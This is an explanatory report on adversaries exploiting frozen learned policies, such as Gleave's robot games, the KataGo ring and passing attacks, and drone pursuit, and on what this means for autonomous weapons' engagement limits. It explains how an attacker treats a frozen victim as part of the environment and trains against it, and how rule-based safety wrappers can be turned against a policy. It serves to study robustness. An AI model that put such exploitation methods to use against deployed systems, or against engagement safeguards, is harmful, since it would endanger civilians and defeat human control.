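# Adversaries deliberately driving learned policies into unsafe or unlawful behavior

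## Learned policies, engagement limits and the ways an adversary can act on them

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross first published in October 2025. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as mines do. But a growing number of drones, and several experimental aircraft, carry software that engineers trained on data instead of writing rule by rule. Trained software can perform well on average and still fail when an opponent tries to make it fail. An enemy might therefore be able to use manoeuvres, decoys or false sensor signals to make an autonomous weapon violate the limits on what it may attack. Whether additional safety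 software would prevent this is an open question. No public study found so far has tested this on a weapon in service. The available evidence comes from games, simulations, mathematical proofs, drone flights, wartime records, official documents and legal analysis.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. An observation is the sensor data at a given moment, such as a camera image, a radar return or the system's own speed. In current research the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies (2017)*, an early study of how such systems fail, describes policies that map raw inputs directly to a distribution over actions. The usual notation is π(a | o), the probability that the policy π outputs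 action a when the observation is o.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, and a training program scores the result with a number called the reward, then adjusts the system's weights to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. The program normally tries to maximise a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. A rule, however obvious to the designers, has no effect on what the system learns unless it appears in the reward or in a separate constraint.

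Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the systems in training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied a typical case in which simulated robots built by another research group compete one against one in games such as sumo and a football penalty shootout. Each robot observed the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. It was rewarded mainly for winning, and trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Self-play produces strong players because the opponents improve along with the learner, but it uncovers only the weaknesses those opponents happen to find.

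Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a trained policy and then freeze it so that later training cannot introduce new faults. There is also legal pressure to freeze policies in weapons, since the ICRC regards a weapon whose functioning can change after activation as especially hard to reconcile with the law of war. But an opponent who discovers a weakness in a frozen policy can count on it still being there later.

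### Controllers and target recognisers

A learned controller, such as a policy that steers an aircraft or a robot, outputs an action, while a learned target recogniser outputs a description. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), divides the recogniser's work into three steps. The software detects something of interest in the sensor data, classifies it (as a vehicle, a person or a structure), and then tracks it, updating its position and projecting where it may go next.

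Recognisers and controllers can be distinguished more reliably by their output than by how they are trained. A recogniser outputs a label, so if it mislabels a lorry, an operator, a hand-written rule or a controller still has to act on that label. A controller outputs the action itself, so its error is already a movement or a shot. Recognisers usually learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, while reinforcement learners gather examples as they act, but some Ukrainian recognisers also use reinforcement learning, according to CSIS.

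The game experiments attack controllers, but most of the learned software publicly known to be in weapons is recognisers and navigation aids. Applying a finding about one kind of component to the other therefore requires a separate argument.

### Engagement limits

An engagement limit is a fixed condition on when, where or against what a weapon may use force. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons' types of target, the duration, scale and geographic scope of their operation, and the situations in which they are used, so that they operate only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. It also wants human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, already covers part of this. It requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that a system will complete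 its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. Scharre (2023), who annotated the revised directive for the Center for a New American Security, noted that the original text limited only time, not area.

| Limit | Example | What the weapon has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside a marked stretch of sea | Its own position and the target's |
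| Time window | Attack only within an hour of activation | Elapsed time |
| Target type | Attack only warships | What the object in view is |
| Civilian presence | Hold fire if civilians are near | Who and what else is there |
| Human authorisation | Hold fire until an operator approves | Whether a genuine approval has arrived |

Elapsed time and position are part of the weapon's own state. Onboard instruments can measure both, and designers can state the possible measurement error quite precisely. Position is less secure than time because many systems get it from satellite signals, which originate outside the weapon.

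The weapon has to infer the target type and whether civilians are present. According to the ICRC, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or electromagnetic signals, and its software compares the readings with a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A commander who orders attacks only on tanks therefore gets a machine that attacks only what matches the tank profile. The intended targets and the objects that match the profile are nearly the same for warships and military radars, but they can differ completely for a house or a civilian lorry, which becomes a lawful target only through the way somebody uses it. A profile of its shape or heat does not capture that use.

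Two of the limits in the table depend on both the drone's internal state and facts about the outside world. An area limit can depend on the target's position as well as the drone's, since a drone may be inside its permitted area while its target is outside it. Human authorisation depends on whether a message arrived, which is an internal matter, and on whether the message is genuine, which is an external fact. The operator may also be looking at pictures from the same sensors that the enemy is trying to deceive.

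### What each route requires of an adversary

An opponent can move, stop, approach or retreat in ways that lead a policy to respond badly. Gleave and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the opponent and does not need to see the victim's weights. The attacker can influence the victim's observations through the opponent's behaviour but cannot edit them directly. Similarly, other road users can change what a self-driving car's camera records by physically moving, but they cannot make a building vanish from the image.

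The attacker does need to practice against the victim. In the experiments, it could observe the victim's actions without limit, and it trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of what the victims had received. The victim also had to stay fixed. If π_v is the frozen victim's policy, the next state of the game depends on the attacker's action and on a victim action drawn from π_v(· | s), where s is the current state. The attacker can therefore treat the victim as part of the environment, which reduces the two-player game to an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. Opponents trained in this way can win by causing the victim to fail, without playing the game well.

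Practicing against a learned policy is the hardest part of such an attack for a military adversary, because encounters in war are few and dangerous compared with 20 million simulated steps. There is no public evidence that any armed force has had comparable access to an enemy's learned controller or to a faithful simulation of one.

**Decoys.** A decoy is an object or vehicle made to be mistaken for something else. Its maker needs to know roughly what the enemy's sensors measure, make an object that resembles the real thing to those sensors, and put it where the weapon will look. The maker doesn't need access to the software or a series of trials. CSIS reports that both Ukrainian and Russian forces frequently deploy inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse both recognition software and human operators.

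The same study also reports that AI recognition can pick out decoys that deceive the human eye. Both claims may be true at different times, since recognisers need a steady supply of new battlefield data as the other side changes its methods. The favourable claim deserves more caution, because the study draws on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who have reasons to speak well of their products. A drone that destroys an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a munition, but deception is more serious when the object that matches the profile is civilian or has civilians beside it.

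**False sensor signals.** Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. To reach the sensor, the adversary needs suitable equipment and some knowledge of the signal the sensor expects. Jamming, by contrast, drowns out the real signal. A jammed receiver can often detect that it has lost information, while a spoofed one keeps operating on wrong information. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

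Laboratory studies often skip the physical step and alter the digital input directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* did this to policies for four Atari video games, trained with three different algorithms, and found all of them vulnerable, though policies from two of the algorithms were more resistant. Some of the attacks assumed full knowledge of the policy, while others assumed only access to the training environment, such as the simulator. Gleave and colleagues object that a real attacker usually cannot write to another system's inputs. The Atari results are good evidence of what a false input can do once it arrives, but not that an enemy could deliver it.

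### Two ways for a limit to fail

Suppose a drone may attack only military vehicles inside a marked area. It can break that limit because its policy outputs a wrong command or because its position data is false. In the first case, the drone's position reading and its classification of the vehicle ahead are both correct, but the vehicle moves in a way unlike anything in training, and the policy's command carries the attack over the boundary. In the second case, the navigation receiver has accepted a false position, so the software places the drone inside the area when it is outside. Any attack there is forbidden, even though the policy, the boundary check and the target check all work as designed.

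Let s be the true situation, ŝ the weapon's estimate of it and a the action. A limit is a set of permitted pairs of situation and action. The weapon makes a wrong choice when ŝ agrees with s on everything relevant but (s, a) is forbidden. A false picture causes a violation when (ŝ, a) is permitted but (s, a) is not. The opponent's behaviour mainly affects the choice of action. In the robot games, the victims received accurate readings of their opponents' joint positions and acted badly on them. Decoys and spoofing mainly distort the picture. The two can overlap, since a vehicle that imitates the driving pattern of another type of vehicle is using behaviour as a decoy.

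A safety wrapper is a separate component between the policy and the hardware that checks each proposed action and blocks or changes it if it would break a limit. A shield is a wrapper that allows only actions from a list computed to be safe in the current state. A safety filter changes a control command as little as possible to keep the system inside a safe region. Similarly, the US Department of Defense requires a system that cannot stay within its constraints to end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Wrappers are well suited to preventing wrong choices because they do not depend on the policy having learned the rule. A false picture is harder to handle because the wrapper also works from ŝ. If its information comes from the same deceived sensor, it will approve the forbidden action. Designers can add safety margins for sensor error, but these help only while the true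 error stays within the size they assumed, and an adversary has reason to exceed it.

### Where weapons use learning in 2026

Most autonomous weapons now in use are simpler than the debate about them suggests. According to the ICRC, they attack missiles and other projectiles, radars or warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time, though mines are a large exception. Autonomous weapons include close-in defence guns and some loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target to appear. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target defined beforehand, doesn't meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if its software is sophisticated.

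Learned software has spread fastest in that second group, above all in Ukraine. In March 2025 CSIS found that AI was used there for recognition, tracking and navigation, while people made the engagement decisions. Ukrainian forces had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones in total. According to the study's interviews, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, describes drones that store a target's image and follow the target when the radio link fails, but could not yet distinguish between targets without human help. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called this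 "task-level autonomy".

KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still describes military AI as mainly human-in-the-loop. The priorities it identifies are recognition modules, navigation without GPS and guidance in the last stretch of flight. A September report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, likewise concluded that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. However, Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year.

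In June 2026 a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to a summary of New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the claim to the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy and adds that ten drones took part near Chasiv Yar and cut their communications link. Kyiv has not confirmed the account. If it is accurate, the area was the only engagement limit that anyone has described, and nothing on board distinguished soldiers from other people. Officially Ukraine fields no such systems, and Small Wars Journal reports that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition seems to conflict with the use of autonomous terminal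 lock guidance in mid-range Ukrainian drones, reported by The Strategist, an Australian policy magazine. Perhaps the prohibition covers choosing a target but not pursuing one that a person has already chosen.

Public documentation of AI controlling the aircraft itself comes mainly from testing. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16, with a pilot aboard who can take over by flipping a switch. An earlier programme had flown an AI agent in a dogfight. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, such mock fights within visual range are now routine, and combat at longer range is the next step. Uncrewed aircraft intended for service are also moving toward AI control. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a fighter pilot giving high-level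 directives to one of them in October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Hivemind software from the company Shield AI had flown several in formation and through tactics for combat beyond visual range.

An "AI agent" in such announcements is not necessarily a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and DARPA did not say in its announcement how it had trained the F-16's agent. It is not publicly known whether any weapon in service lets such a policy control its manoeuvres or decide whether to fire. It is also not publicly known how manufacturers build engagement limits into their software, whether a separate wrapper enforces those limits, or how either performs against an opponent trying to defeat it.

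## Game experiments in which opponents win by causing failures

Researchers have attacked learned policies most thoroughly in games, because a game has a clear loser and a computer can replay it millions of times. In the best-known experiments, the opponent plays badly by ordinary standards but still wins because its moves trigger errors that self-play training did not correct in the victim. The victims' observations are accurate throughout, so they fail by choosing the wrong actions rather than by acting on false information.

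### The frozen victim as part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game, a standard framework in which the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions. If the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_v in state s, the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v). Each player tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. Neither can work out its best policy alone, because that depends on the other player's policy, which may also be changing.

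Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. If the victim always draws its action from the same π_v, the adversary can average over that action:

T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_v(a_v | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v), where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions.

The victim's action has disappeared from the left-hand side. What remains is the transition rule of a Markov decision process, the formal name for a single-player learning problem, and the same averaging works for the reward. The adversary needs to know neither T nor π_v. It only has to act, see what happens and adjust. (Some of the victims had a memory, in which case the state must include what the memory holds, but the argument is the same.)

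Drone researchers also freeze opponents' policies, but to train controllers rather than attack them. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained one small drone to chase another. When both learn at once, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and training tends to cycle or lose earlier skills, so the researchers froze the policies on one side while the other side trained. Any developer who freezes a policy after validating it gives an attacker the same stability.

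### Robots that fall without being touched

Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for results, with a positive score for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. Training an adversary against one victim took about eight hours on four processor cores. The clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a two-legged blocker tries to stop a two-legged runner from reaching a finish line. The trained adversary, playing as the blocker, never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could go past, falls over without any contact.

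| Blocker | Runner | Games the blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | Sees the blocker | 47% |
| Adversary | Sees the blocker | 86% |
| Normal opponent | Cannot see the blocker | 78% |
| Adversary | Cannot see the blocker | About 1% |
| Random or motionless | Sees the blocker | Under 1% |

The researchers blinded the runner by replacing only its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way or by being a strong blocker, it would have beaten this runner too, so its body position must do its damage through what the victim observes. The same runner lost far more often to a normal blocker, so blinding is not a general remedy. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average, but observing the adversary's position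 hurt these networks.

The runner beat the random and motionless blockers almost every time, although it had never trained against either, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its losses to the adversary. The adversary's behaviour has to be both strange and fitted to the victim. In the penalty shootout, random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of games, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the adversary's success there. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found that the adversary pushed it furthest from its normal pattern. Random opponents pushed it almost as far without winning, so abnormal activity alone does not make a victim lose.

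An adversary does worse when the game restricts what it can do. In sumo, a player loses by falling, so the adversary could not win by lying down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, a lower share than ordinary opponents won.

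Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to exploit as the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. They repeated the sumo game with four-legged "ants", whose joint positions take up 15 numbers, compared with 24 for the two-legged robots. The adversary won much less often. That fits the hypothesis, but it could also be because four-legged robots are harder to topple.

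### Two ways to beat a superhuman Go program

The robots may have fallen because they were poorly trained. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the best publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then examines possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Without search, the network plays like a weak professional. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human.

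The first adversary exploited passing. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early, then passed as well and won on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. In one sample, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but its true win rate was 1.2 per cent. Even a little search largely fixed the problem, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

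Some observers considered this a technicality. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead, whereas the computer rules count everything left on the board, so KataGo might have been following human custom. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off the program's features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on the computer rules under which it lost. The reply is sound, but the exploit still depends on a quirk of the scoring rules.

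After a rule against early passing blocked the first exploit, a new training run produced an adversary with a second one. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Someone who has played Go for a few months could see the danger and save the group, but KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

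| KataGo's search per move | Games | Wins for the ring-capturing adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the rule against early passing and the last two for KataGo without it. The rule makes little difference here, as the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits when KataGo played without it. The 72 per cent win rate comes from only fifty games and is compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 84 per cent. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at ten million visits it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

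The two attacks needed very different amounts of training. The passing adversary used 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo and played about 92,000 training games. The ring-capturing adversary used 14 per cent and played about 1.01 million games, under 2 per cent of the number KataGo had played. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing power, already won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

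Both attacks relied on extensive access to KataGo. The attackers had what the paper calls grey-box access, meaning they could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They also started the adversary against weak early versions of KataGo, which its developers had published, and moved it up to stronger ones, because a beginner that plays only a superhuman opponent loses every game and has little to learn from.

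The ring-capturing adversary, which was trained against KataGo, also beat two other superhuman programs without further training, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a public Go server, without a computer's help. Other players have since beaten several more programs in this way. The automated adversary had learned to predict KataGo's moves in particular and was often wrong about other programs' moves, while the human understood the plan and could adjust it.

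KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that later versions trained on such positions still lost to new forms of the ring attack. The problem is not limited to KataGo. A parallel attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, won 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits.

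### Why a high rating does not settle the matter

The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team defeated it, and it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. In those games it still chose moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo, which probably hurt its results, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have made much difference.

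A set of players is transitive if they can be ranked so that each beats everyone below. These Go players can't be ranked this way, because the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any human. The robots show the same pattern, with the blind runner doing worse than the sighted one against normal opponents but far better against the adversary. Before these results, some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as the players improve, which would have made top programs hard to beat this way.

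A chess-style Elo rating assumes that skill is transitive, so it can place all players on a single scale and predict results between players who have never met. A policy's average score against a pool of opponents works in a similar way. Neither measures how the policy would do against an opponent from outside the pool that has trained specifically against it. If a learned pilot wins nearly all its mock dogfights, for example, the results show only that it is good against the pilots it faced.

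Exploitability measures the worst case directly. For a victim policy π_v it is

E(π_v) = max u_α(π_α, π_v) − u*,

where u_α is the adversary's expected score, the maximum is over every possible opponent π_α, and u* is what the adversary would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose a win in Go counts as +1 and a loss as −1, with colours drawn at random, so that u* is zero. An adversary that wins 97.3 per cent of games scores 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least about 0.95, out of a possible 1. Go has far too many positions for anyone to compute the maximum itself. Every adversary that researchers train gives a lower bound, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak.

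Some policies do better against opponents trained to exploit them. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports on Solly, a program trained by self-play for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version of Solly gained about one point per round, and those trained against later versions gained steadily less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies from a two-player task and trained an exploiter against each. Almost all the policies that had learned against another player were harder to exploit than one that had learned alone. Self-play removes weaknesses, and in some games it may remove most of them, but KataGo kept at least two despite far more self-play than most systems will ever get.

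### Bystanders, teams and cars

Since 2025, several studies have examined games with more than two parties. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries that take no part in the fight. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the victims fought a computer-controlled enemy while the adversaries controlled neutral units nearby. The adversaries did not need to see the whole map or have access to the victims' rewards. They were rewarded when the victims took damage or were delayed in their task.

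Teams were no safer than single units. The adversaries cut the win rate of a cooperating team of eight soldiers from 95 per cent to 8 per cent, a mixed team of ten units from 96 to zero, and a single soldier from 100 to 4. Peng and colleagues also ran two driving simulations. The success rate of three victim cars on a motorway fell from 100 per cent to 12 per cent when three adversarial cars joined them, and that of a lone car at an intersection fell from 72 to 28.

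These figures compare attack with no attack, so they don't show whether the attacks work by confusing the policy or by obstructing it. A neutral unit standing in a doorway delays a team whether or not it confuses anyone, and three cars blocking the road would also ruin a motorway run. Separating the two effects would require a test like the blind runner, or bystanders that move at random. The distinction matters for a weapon because obstruction makes it fail its task, while confusion might make it do something it should never do.

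Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to write rewards for the adversary tailored to each victim's weaknesses, then trained the adversary further on the moments when a mistake by the victim would matter most. In three motorway tasks, the adversary made the victim fail in 54 to 60 per cent of runs. An adversary trained in the 2019 style, rewarded only for winning, did so in 27 to 33 per cent. The improvement required giving the adversary the victim's observations as well as its own. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that an adversarially trained car made a cooperative driving policy perform worse in simulation.

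Success rates in this literature need careful interpretation. When Jiang and colleagues ran the 2019-style attack on You Shall Not Pass, it won 51 per cent of games, compared with the 86 per cent that Gleave and colleagues had reported for the best of five training runs. Failures in driving are also harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving tasks because road users depend on one another's cooperation, so even a perfect driver can crash if another car is determined to cause a collision. A failure on a simulated motorway is therefore weaker evidence of a defective policy than the runner's fall in You Shall Not Pass.

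### Learned drones against learned drones

Pursuit between drones is closer to a weapon's task, and it has been tested on real machines. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained pursuers and evaders in simulation, then flew them on drones weighing about 40 grams in an indoor arena where a motion-capture system supplied exact positions. Over 42 flights, the policies worked without further training.

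Their simulations show how much a policy's quality depends on which opponents it trained against. One method trained each side only against its latest opponent, while the other kept a growing collection of frozen opponents and gave extra practice against the difficult ones. Each method's score was its win rate against the other methods' policies in its weaker role, pursuer or evader. The method with the collection scored 0.59, and the latest-opponent method scored 0.27. The scores dropped to 0.44 and 0.15 when the starting positions varied more widely, so even the better method's policies depended noticeably on a familiar start.

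*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested drones with a limited field of view and found that the ranking of evaders depended on which pursuer they faced, so no evader was best against every pursuer. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent work on groups of pursuers has mostly trained them against evaders that follow a fixed rule. A pursuer trained this way may do very well in its own tests, but those tests don't include an opponent that learns to exploit its mistakes.

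Varied opponents can also make a policy safer. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real races among up to four drones at speeds up to 22 metres per second. Drones trained against a diverse and changing set of competitors had half as many collisions as drones trained alone, with competitive lap times. However, the most hostile thing those competitors did was block a rival. They were racing to win and received no reward for causing crashes.

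The arena boundary in the pursuit experiments is the closest equivalent in this literature to a limit on the area of engagement. Drones lost reward in training for crossing it. Three of the 42 flights ended with a drone outside, all in one pairing of pursuer and evader that flew only five times; the pursuer left twice and the evader once. These exits are weak evidence that one drone drove the other out, because the researchers deliberately gave neither side any reward for the other's exit, and five flights are too few to distinguish a weakness from chance. They do show that a penalty during training does not guarantee that a policy stays inside.

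### From games to weapons

An opponent facing any frozen policy, including one that flies a weapon, has a single-player problem to solve. The experiments test whether an enemy could solve it, but under conditions that favour the attacker.

The attackers could practise against the victim as often as they wanted, and one StarCraft adversary trained for about 2 million episodes. An enemy could approach this only with a working copy of the weapon's software, which it might get by capturing a weapon if the software survived and still ran. This would resemble the grey-box access to KataGo, but without the published series of weaker versions that the adversary started on. An enemy without a copy would have to develop an attack on a similar system and rely on it transferring. In Go, the automated adversary transferred poorly and the human expert transferred well, so transfer depends on whether a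 person can understand the weakness as a plan. The ring capture can be explained this way, but nobody has explained the runner's fall in such terms, and it may depend on details that change from one network to the next.

The simulation also has to be accurate. This is easy in Go, because the rules fully define the game, and the robot adversaries were tested in the same simulator they trained in. Physical systems are harder to simulate. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues randomised the mass, thrust and drag of their simulated drones so that the policies would tolerate errors, and the policies transferred successfully to real drones. But they still had to change the capture distance from 10 centimetres to 15, because the real drones' propeller guards touched before their centres came within 10 centimetres of each other. They were also modelling their own drones, whereas an enemy would have to model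 someone else's system, including its sensors.

The policies that fly real drones send commands straight from the network 50 times a second. They may therefore be vulnerable in the same way as KataGo without search, which lost every game to the ring attack. But they observe only six numbers about the opponent, its relative position and velocity, compared with 24 in the robot games. If Gleave and colleagues are right that policies are easier to attack when they observe more about the opponent, this should make the drone policies harder to attack. A controller that flies by camera would lose this protection, since an opponent can change thousands of pixels by moving.

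The largest gap between these experiments and attacks on weapons is the difference between losing a game and breaking a limit. In theory this gap is small. The adversary's reward can be anything that depends on the state and the two actions, so the reduction still holds if the adversary is rewarded when the victim takes a forbidden action. But the robot, Go and drone experiments did not use such a reward, so their win rates do not show how often an enemy could make a weapon violate its limits. Most blunders would not be violations. A drone that loses its target or crashes in a field has failed its operator without attacking anything it shouldn't. However, a game rewards an adversary for winning most of the time, while a single unlawful strike may be enough for an enemy who wants one. The 3.5 per cent success rate against ELF OpenGo would be alarming if each success were an attack on a civilian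 vehicle.

KataGo chooses only among legal moves, so it made no illegal moves even in the games it lost to the adversaries. The drones had to learn to stay inside their boundary from a penalty for crossing it, and three flights ended outside. A program can determine exactly from the board whether a Go move is legal, which is much easier than establishing from the air whether a lorry is military.

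## Experiments on repairing policies after an opponent has exploited them

After an opponent finds a way to beat a frozen policy, developers can train the policy on the attack and freeze it again, which researchers call adversarial training. Developers can also forbid the losing move without changing the policy, or rebuild the network on a different design. Researchers tried all three on the robots and Go programs between 2019 and 2024. Retraining the policy and forbidding the move stopped, or nearly stopped, the attacks they targeted. But every new adversary that researchers trained against a repaired policy found another way to win.

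### Retraining the robot runner

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner from You Shall Not Pass by training the finished network further, this time against the adversary that had been beating it. The adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent.

One retrained runner played only against the adversary, while the other played against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. Both learned to beat the adversary, but the first forgot how to play against a normal blocker, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the runner's weights to earn more reward against the opponents it meets, but the same weights also control how it plays against every other opponent. If normal blockers never appear in training, nothing corrects a change that makes the runner worse against them.

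Mixing the opponents provided that correction but made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which won 57 per cent of their games, up from 48 per cent before the repair. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that were useful against normal blockers but easy for an adversary to manipulate. If so, a runner that learned to ignore those cues would lose some ordinary skill.

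New adversaries trained against the two repaired runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they beat the original runner too. However, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without contact. The researchers concluded that retraining protects against attacks that work by confusing the runner, and recommended trying it on a larger scale. In a weapon this would be progress, since confusion is the more dangerous kind of failure, but the evidence comes from only one runner in one game.

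### A rule against passing early

Wang and colleagues repaired KataGo's first weakness without retraining the program. They added a rule in ordinary code that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could no longer lose, so that passing could not change the result. The rule is a simple shield because it removes an option from the policy when that option is unsafe. Of everything tried in the game experiments, it most closely resembles an engagement limit imposed on a learned policy.

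The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against KataGo with the rule. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits per move.

Renewed training against the protected program then produced the adversary that captures rings of stones. Wang and colleagues checked that none of its wins came through early passing. The rule therefore still prevented that kind of loss after an opponent had trained at length against it, even though KataGo lost almost every game.

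That is encouraging for engagement limits, but the passing rule had two advantages. Passing is a single, identifiable action, and the program can compute from the board, without error, whether passing is safe. Nobody could write a similar rule against losing a ring, because each move that leads to the loss is legal and the danger builds over many moves. A ban on firing outside a marked area is more like the passing rule than a duty to avoid endangering civilians is.

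Rules can also give an opponent something to exploit. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 follow-up by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, describes an adversary that begins by passing several times. When the adversary played black, KataGo could have won immediately by passing in reply, because white receives extra points for moving second. But a built-in KataGo setting against early passing, separate from the rule that Wang and colleagues wrote, stopped it from passing. With the setting off, the attack no longer worked when the adversary played black, though the researchers expect that training would then have found a different attack.

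Another adversary used the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves that rule forbids. In both attacks, KataGo followed the rules and lost because the opponent had arranged for a rule to block the move it needed. A safety wrapper that blocks a weapon's actions could give an adversary the same opportunity if the policy has not learned to account for the wrapper when planning.

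### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play training games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent, as online players found more versions of the attack. Keeping the share small protected KataGo's strength in normal games.

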